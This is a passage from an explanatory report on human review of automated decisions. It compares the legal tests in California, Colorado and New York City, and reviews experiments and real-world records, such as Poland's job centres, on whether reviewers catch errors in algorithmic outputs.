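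This describes a competent reviewer fairly well, but it sets no minimum for how long the reviewer must spend or how much other information they must consider. A recruiter on a ninety-second quota who has taken the vendor's course, can reject the score and glances at each CV could plausibly claim to meet it. To show otherwise, an investigator would have to argue that glancing at a CV doesn't count as analysis.

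A business that fails the test must give notice before it collects the data, including what part any human plays, and must explain the decision on request. It must also normally let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many smaller employers are exempt from all these rules, because California's privacy law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

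### Colorado looks at the output

Colorado takes a different approach in SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. According to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law replaces a broader AI law from 2024 and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Small companies and nonprofits must comply, but some organisations that comply with other laws are exempt.

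The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as signed, applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be a more than trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses don't count, nor does a tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

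Suppose a trained recruiter carefully studies a candidate's score and CV, then rejects the candidate partly because of the score. Under California's test a human was involved, so the state's rules on automated decisions don't apply. Colorado's law does apply on the face of the statute, because the score was a factor and affected the outcome. To avoid it, the employer must show that the output made little difference, in addition to having a competent reviewer.

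Industry groups objected to this low threshold. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, urged Colorado to raise it and pointed to California's narrower wording. A single standard would be easier for companies operating in both states. But California's wording would also let an employer avoid the law by adding a person who usually agrees with the machine, a loophole that Colorado has narrowed.

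The exclusion for summaries may become the more popular way to avoid the statute. A vendor could replace a score of 43 with a paragraph saying the same candidate has "limited relevant experience". The statute partly prevents this, since the exclusion applies only to tools that do nothing except summarise or present information, and a system that makes an inference influencing the outcome stays covered. But deciding whether a sentence is a summary or an inference will be harder than spotting a score.

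### Proving that a person decided

The Colorado attorney general adopted detailed rules under the law on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quoted the adopted text on 3 December, when the rules were not yet final. The rules presume that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or during the decision.

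The deployer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had the time reasonably necessary to do so. It can also show that the person had the authority to conduct their own review and enough expertise in the subject. A decision that departed from the output can also serve as evidence.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

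This places the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. It also makes time relevant to whether the law applies, which neither the AI Act nor California's test does expressly. An employer that bought a tool so that recruiters could process each application in ninety seconds would have to explain why ninety seconds was enough for an independent review. Staney doubts that many recruitment teams could produce such evidence today, since they have measured how fast recruiters work but not how they reach decisions.

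The attorney general's first draft, in August, offered two versions of the test. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged that employers could satisfy one more easily and more readily claim that their tools fell outside the law. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft's presumption required, among other conditions, that the output match the final outcome. The adopted rules include a mismatch in the evidence that can rebut the presumption.

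If a manager's departures from the tool's output in other cases count as evidence, an employer benefits from having some, and a manager can create them by rejecting a few high scorers at random. A careful manager who agrees with an accurate tool would have fewer to show. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking why the manager departed from the output, since a manager who did so at random would have no real reason to give.

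The rebuttal also fits the statute imperfectly. The hiring manager in the example might interview two candidates, find them equally good, and choose the one with the higher AI score. Even if the review was independent, well informed and unhurried, the score would have decided the outcome. The evidence listed in the rules would favour a rebuttal, but the statute's definition of material influence would weigh against it. An employer could avoid this problem by hiding the score until the manager has recorded a decision, much as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud score from staff, but this doesn't help if the software has already filtered out most applicants.

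### Review after the decision

Colorado's law has a second use for a human. Once a covered system has contributed to an adverse outcome, the affected person can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's signed text is among the most detailed in any statute. The deployer must designate an individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That individual must:

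- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The vendor must give the deployer instructions for human review where that applies, but it doesn't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

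The requirement not to default to the output comes close to prohibiting automation bias, whereas the AI Act only requires vendors to help people stay aware of it. A violation is hard to prove in a single case, because a reviewer who defaults to the output and one who independently agrees with it produce the same letter. The requirement is a little easier to enforce under the adopted rules because AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer presumably can't ask a chatbot to summarise the candidate's file and then approve the summary. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft also required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate.

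The deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to send a disclosure that explains the system's role. It then has 15 days to answer a request for further information. If the person asks for human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A job applicant rejected on 1 March might receive the disclosure on 31 March and ask for a review on 5 April. The employer could lawfully reply as late as 20 May, 80 days after the rejection, by which time it will probably have filled the job. A review on the same timetable may be more useful to someone disputing a rent deposit or an insurance claim.

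People can also correct factual errors in their data, but the statute doesn't require deployers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date and ask for reconsideration. If the date was right but the score was unreasonable, only the human review can help.

The deployer must offer the right to review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute doesn't define the phrase. Seyfarth reports that the August draft listed factors for judging it and presumed in favour of review for some outcomes. Such rules are important because review costs most when a company rejects thousands of people by machine. If volume alone made review unreasonable, the companies that automate the most would have the least duty to offer it, even though a wrong rule in their software can do the most damage.

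### Objections and the pause in enforcement

Business groups complained most consistently about having too little time to comply. In September AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, warned that firms might have two months or less to recruit and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and set up record-keeping. The rules were adopted about six weeks before the law's start date. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted enforcement delayed until 2028 and argued that several draft provisions exceeded the attorney general's powers. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, speakers at the October hearing also raised concerns about conflicts with existing laws.

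In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies get at least twelve months to adapt after the final rules, and that the presumption be narrower and closer to the statute. The attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted, but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind anyone later. As a fallback, the Chamber proposed phasing in the duties, starting with those of highest impact, with human review as its example.

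EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling instead for stronger rules. The businesses have a good case on timing, because nobody can train reviewers to a standard that is still changing. Their case against the presumption is weaker, because the presumption applies only to outputs that a decision-maker has seen, and an employer with a real review process can rebut it with records that a well-run process would produce anyway.

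For now, a lawsuit has given companies much of the delay they wanted. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to overturn the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The attorney general then agreed not to enforce that law, or any replacement, until the rulemaking was over, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). In the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April, a magistrate judge approved a pause.

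The pause on Colorado's AI Act could last well into 2027. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction after the final adoption of rules under the Act or a replacement law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that alleged violations occurring up to 14 days after the court decides on that request are safe from investigation and penalties.

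Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. An applicant rejected by a Denver employer in January 2027 will have a legal right to ask for human review, but if the employer ignores the request, the applicant will have to rely on the attorney general to enforce that right under this law.

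### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried a narrow threshold. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define that phrase as relying solely on the tool's output, giving the output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

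An employer that gives an interview the same weight as the score can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. It makes this assessment itself and needn't publish it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tools, or decided that their recruiters played a large enough part. The paper's title refers to the problem that an outsider can't tell which.

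The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The low number of published audits is therefore good evidence that the law has produced little transparency, but weaker evidence of how many employers have violated it. Colorado's presumption addresses this weakness by requiring an employer that claims a person decided to be able to prove it.

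### One applicant in five places

A hotel chain receives 400 applications for a manager's job, and its software scores and ranks them. One applicant, Maya, comes 212th because the software has misread the two years she ran her own guesthouse as unemployment. In one version, a recruiter opens the list, invites the top 20 and rejects the other 380 with a click. In the other, the recruiter spends five minutes on each CV, about 33 hours in all, with the score on the screen. The recruiter is free to ignore the score, writes down reasons and invites some people from far down the list.

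| Place and law | Bulk rejection | Every CV read, score visible | What Maya gains if the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich: GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated; the click adds nothing | Probably outside, unless the chain still "draws strongly" on a score from another firm | The chain needs a legal ground and must provide safeguards, normally including human intervention |
| Manchester: UK Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Probably outside | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
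| San Francisco: California's privacy rules | Covered, if the business is large enough | Outside, if the recruiter understands the score | Notice and an explanation; possibly no opt-out or appeal, because this is hiring |
| Denver: Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covered, with no rebuttal | Presumed covered, but the recruiter's notes may rebut this | A disclosure, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
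| New York: Local Law 144 | Covered | Outside, unless the score outweighs everything else or overrules the recruiter | Advance notice and a published bias audit, but no human review |

Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, it will cover the software in Munich in both versions, because its design duties still hold when a person takes part.

None of the five tests depends on who employs the recruiter. If the chain paid a contractor to read the CVs, it could still argue that a human had decided. In Denver it would need the contractor's records of how much time each reader had and what they looked at, so it would be wise to secure access to those records in the contract. In New York it could reach its own conclusion without showing Maya anything.

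These tests also do little to establish whether the recruiter decides correctly. In five minutes, a recruiter can notice that Maya ran a guesthouse, but one who has already seen a low score may read the same lines and see a gap. If that recruiter analysed the CV and had the power to invite her, California's rules on automated decisions would not apply, and Maya would have no right under them to find out what the software had concluded.

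## Do reviewers catch errors in experiments?

A recruiter reviewing automated decisions can pass every legal test for human involvement and still make the decisions worse. Reviewers correct some wrong outputs but also make some correct ones wrong, so review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Researchers running an experiment can count both because, unlike a deployer in ordinary work, they know which outputs were wrong.

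### When review reduces errors

Let e be the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. As a share of all outputs, reviewers correct e × c and spoil (1 − e) × f. Review lowers the total number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

At the benefits agency, e is 5%. Suppose the reviewers catch 30% of the wrong stops and override 2% of the correct ones. They correct 150 of the 500 errors but create 190 new ones among the 9,500 correct recommendations, so the total number of errors rises from 500 to 540. With the same false-override rate, they would have to catch more than 38% of the wrong stops to reduce the number of errors.

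Review becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If the system were wrong 20% of the time, reviewers who overrode 2% of its correct outputs would need to catch more than 8% of its mistakes to reduce total errors. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewers would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every mistake.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The agency's 150 corrections let households keep money they are owed, while the 190 new errors continue payments that should have stopped. If a wrong stop does w times as much harm as a wrong continuation, review reduces total harm when w × e × c exceeds (1 − e) × f. In the example, w must be above about 1.27. If a wrong stop is twice as bad, review cuts the harm from 1,000 units to 890, even though it increases the number of errors.

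The EDPS suggests that reviewers could learn in training which kind of error to watch for. Wrongly flagging a bank payment as fraud annoys a customer, whereas missing a breast cancer can kill a patient. Telling reviewers to watch for one kind of error will probably raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate, so the deployer should decide how many extra false overrides it will accept.

The formula compares the system alone with the system plus a reviewer, which is the comparison that matters for a safeguard. Many experiments instead test whether AI advice helps people, by comparing people who have it with people who don't. These experiments don't show whether people improve on the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen that made both comparisons. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted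 more accurately than those who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

### What earlier research found

Research on automation bias began in aviation. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. A reviewer at the benefits agency who approves a wrong decision to stop payments makes an error of commission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes this research, explains that people can also rely on a machine too little, often because it has given them false alarms.

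In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, so the averages are out of date, but the pattern should still hold where reviewers have no better way of finding the right answer than the system does.

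### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks in February 2023, to create a pool of applicants whose performance they knew. In the hiring task, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending task, they borrowed 100 units of experimental currency, which an investment turned into 300, and then chose how much to repay. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

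The team then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and a questionnaire score that stood in for a job interview. A "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, each of the 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each characteristic the model used and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

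Participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

| Task and AI | Average result of the professionals' choices | Average result of the AI's recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 units repaid | – |
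| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance. AI advice didn't improve their results, although always following it would have. The AI's advantage may be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers used cross-validation to train and test the models on the same 528 people.

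The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this bias. The generic model pushed choices towards men, the direction the researchers had warned about, but their two accounts differ on how far. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the bias turned into discrimination against women. One section of the longer report describes a smaller bias against men overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

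The generic model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had not disadvantaged Italians when deciding alone. The fair model didn't reduce German professionals' bias against Italians.

The professionals could ignore most of the advice and still absorb its bias because even a weak influence can shift the overall results if it pushes thousands of choices the same way. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low uptake to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. A reviewer who is averse to algorithms isn't necessarily a good safeguard. If the benefits agency's reviewers overrode 45% of recommendations, right and wrong alike, they would correct 225 wrong stops and create 4,275 new errors.

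The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. This eases the worry that a prejudiced reviewer could use a fair system's unbiased score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but it also means the fair model did not reduce the influence of those preferences.

The professionals had little insight into their own use of the AI. Those who reported relying on it were no more likely to have followed it than those who did not, and users of the two models rated them as equally fair despite the warning. A regulator that asks reviewers how critically they treat a system should therefore give their answers little weight.

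The experiment was a hard test for the professionals, because they had almost the same information as the AI and could not get more. A recruiter who can interview a candidate has a better chance of learning something that the software lacks. The professionals were also choosing between two people, whereas many reviewers approve or reject a single recommendation. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a human will remove a system's bias, but weaker evidence about how many errors a well-informed reviewer would catch.

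### More uptake, less accuracy

If people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its answers, human review might be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy a little. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well they had done in a maths test. They could get help from either a statistical model's estimate or one made by humans. The researchers matched the two estimates almost exactly and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

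When the students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Overrides are most useful for large errors, but the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones. When they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less.

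Greater uptake can make up for some lost accuracy if people would otherwise use a worse method. In this experiment the alternative was just as accurate, so greater uptake could not improve accuracy. The students were not experts and had no information beyond the profiles. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to depend on the system's reliability and the reviewer's expertise.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

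*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

This gives figures that fit the formula. The table's last column applies the formula to 100 mammograms with the same share of wrong suggestions as those 40, so the AI alone would make 30 errors.

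| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Errors per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

The less experienced readers would have been more accurate if they had copied the suggestions. The very experienced readers caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but they were only about as accurate as the system because they also overrode many correct ones. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, catching errors and overriding correct suggestions at the same rates would raise the number of errors from 5 per 100 to about 20. But readers might trust a better system more and override it less, which would lower both rates.

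In experiments, wrong advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also misleads doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted clinically significant errors in some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

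The trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include a group without AI. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians took part. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

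The doctors with access to the model therefore didn't get all the useful information it could provide, although they could still use their own judgement. They may have ignored correct suggestions, asked poor questions or rarely consulted it. These doctors failed to use good advice, whereas participants in the trial with planted errors followed bad advice. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, and measures that reduce one may increase the other.

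*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this field use written cases. A real patient can answer further questions, which may help the doctor notice wrong advice. The trials also used older models than today's. If newer models make fewer errors, doctors would have to review their advice better to improve on it.

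### Where people did better

Some reviewers resist bad outputs. The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It places them in the UK, but the best-known study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff responded when a technical fault made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

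Unlike the Commission's participants, these workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had an independent basis for doubting a score. The fault was also unplanned, which makes the evidence more realistic than a laboratory task. However, a "wrong" score here means one that differed from the score the tool should have shown, so the result doesn't establish that staff made the right decision about each child.

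Some reviewers use extra information better than others. *Man and machine* describes research in which judges could depart from algorithmic recommendations, and a subset of them outperformed the algorithm. A model trained with additional information was better at predicting these judges' decisions, which suggests that they were using it well. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

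AI can also help people check documents. Courts issue default judgments against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, often over a debt, and someone has to check that the creditor's papers support the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages made 62% fewer errors about the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt. They made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

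*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on US food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. The caseworkers were not checking a decision that a machine had already made, but the trial suggests that accurate advice helps reviewers. Ease of checking may also explain why some review tasks go better than others. A reader can compare a cited address with the original in seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to read the whole mammogram again.

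### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers learn to trust a system that is usually right. Most of the wrong suggestions misled the radiologists after only ten correct ones. A reviewer at the benefits agency sees one wrong stop in every 20 files on average, and may never find out which one it was. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare. Some of this trust is reasonable, since a system that is right 95% of the time deserves more trust than one that is right half the time. But the reviewer trusts every output equally, including the ones that should look odd.

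According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), one of several flawed assumptions behind human oversight is that the system will flag unusual cases. A system may not detect that a case is beyond its capabilities, or may have no way to pass it to a person. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert staff when, for example, official income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Without such an alert, a case in which two people with the same name have been confused looks like any other to the reviewer.

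Errors are harder to find when information is missing, even when reviewers look for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong outputs. It also cites a simulation in which correct AI support greatly improved the decisions of 223 healthcare professionals, but wrong support made them less accurate than they were with no support. Whether such support helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how strongly people respond to it.

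Reviewers under time pressure are less likely to look for contrary evidence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. A law that requires a person to approve every output may therefore encourage the approach that works worst under a tight quota.

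Reviewers may also agree selectively, accepting outputs that match what they already believe. For example, a benefits reviewer who believes that most claimants cheat would find it convincing when the system wrongly stops a payment. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair one in favour of applicants they preferred. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer thinks about the output but applies the wrong standard. The 13 professionals who were interviewed also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

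Reviewers can have the powers, information and intentions that the EDPS considers necessary for effective oversight and still fail. The radiologists could override every suggestion and had the mammogram in front of them, but most were still misled.

The regulator also says that oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and the formula supports this. If the agency's system were wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, reviewers with a 30% catch rate and a 2% false-override rate would reduce the errors to 1,560. The system with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors without any review.

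### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes more time and should work best when reviewers can reach a sensible answer alone. It could also make them cling to a wrong first answer, so a proper test has to measure how often they override correct outputs as well as how many errors they catch.

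To use this remedy, the benefits agency would have to change its queue. The queue contains only files for which the system recommended a stop, so reviewers know the system's conclusion before they open one. The agency could mix in claims that the system had passed, much as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions adds a control group to its fraud referrals.

Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, with mixed results. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

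To reconcile the results, *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. For example, a benefits reviewer who reads "Payslip from Acme Ltd, born 4 May 1971" can quickly compare the date of birth with the claimant's, whereas "Undeclared income detected" sounds convincing but gives the reviewer little to check.

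Warnings about individual outputs also look promising. In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) let 72 AI-trained physicians consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

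The traffic light gave doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, because it averaged ratings from three other language models. If all the models shared a misconception, the light could turn green for a wrong answer. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the light rather than the benchmark figure, or whether doctors would keep paying attention to the light if far fewer than half of the recommendations were wrong.

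Whether training helps reviewers catch errors seems to depend on its content. The EDPS cites research in which experiencing a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. General training in AI did not protect the 44 physicians from planted errors. It may have helped them somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The evidence that more time would help reviewers working to a ninety-second quota is mostly indirect. Research suggests that time pressure makes automation bias worse, but it doesn't show how much each extra minute would improve accuracy. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues spent around nine minutes on each case and still scored well below the model. Reviewers probably need time to review well, but extra time won't help those who have nothing to check the output against.

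### Remedies that are mostly recommendations

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The reviewers can work in sequence, with the second checking the first, or in parallel, without seeing each other's answers. Working in parallel makes the second reviewer less likely to accept the first one's view.

The effect of adding a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer at the benefits agency catches 30% of wrong stops and overrides 2% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override alone, they catch 51% of the wrong stops but override almost 4% of the correct ones, and total errors rise to about 621. If both must agree to override, total errors fall to about 459, but 455 people still wrongly lose their payments. If a wrong stop counts as twice as bad as a wrong continuation,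 letting either reviewer override is the better rule. Real reviewers would often miss the same difficult cases, so a second reviewer would change less than these figures suggest.

A related method is to have the person and the AI judge separately, then combine their judgements with a formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this makes people and AI more accurate together. The method may suit numerical estimates better than benefit decisions, where the claimant is entitled to a reason and an average of two judgements doesn't provide one.

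There is less direct evidence for other proposals. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals in the Commission's interviews asked for both, but the experiment didn't test either. Faas and colleagues propose twelve considerations for designing oversight software, drawn from four workshops and a theory of what makes work satisfying. These considerations may well make the job more bearable, but the workshops didn't measure whether they help people catch more errors. The EDPS also recommends realistic test cases to keep reviewers alert, which airport security already uses.

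The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the AI Act require randomised trials of human oversight before a high-risk system goes into use. The benefits agency would have to give reviewers files with known answers, under the working conditions they will face, and compare their decisions with the system's. If the trial found biases that the reviewers couldn't prevent, the agency would not be allowed to use the system in its current form.

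## What do records of real review show?

Most evidence about review in working systems comes from administrative statistics, court filings, audits and journalism. These sources usually record how often reviewers changed an output, and sometimes how long they took. They rarely record how many errors the reviewers caught, because nobody established which outputs were wrong. In the cases below, the reviewers worked for the organisation that made the decisions.

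### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two thirds of people were assigned the second profile, which received most of the resources. Around 30% were assigned the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction. Most centres had little to offer them. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could accept or change the profile the software calculated.

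*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports that counsellors accepted 99.4% of the profiles in the first half-year. About half of the counsellors never changed a profile, and in 32% of the offices no counsellor did.

Working conditions explain much of this. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification while the software displayed a reminder that the system recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system,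 argues that research on oversight has focused on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. Unemployed people had no right to appeal their profile, so the counsellor was their main protection against a wrong one.

The ministry responsible took the low correction rate, 0.58%, as a sign that the tool worked, and cited it in place of a proper test of whether the scores measured what they were supposed to. Yet Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found from the ministry's documents that officials knew staff avoided making changes. The ministry later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage changes.

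Overrides probably became more common after that. In a 2019 survey of one counsellor from each of 190 offices, 58% said they always or mostly changed a profile that seemed wrong to them, and 33% said they mostly or always left it unchanged. These are self-reports, which were a poor guide to behaviour in the European Commission's experiment. In an official evaluation, 80% of job centres wanted the system changed, so the low override rate doesn't show that they trusted it.

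The override rate also did not include much of what the counsellors did. In the same survey, 82% reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% heard answers that fitted none of the options in at least half. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people who had no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" for people with poor hygiene. Such choices could change the score, but none counted as an override. The counsellors therefore had a lot of influence over the profile before the software produced it, though they rarely changed it afterwards.

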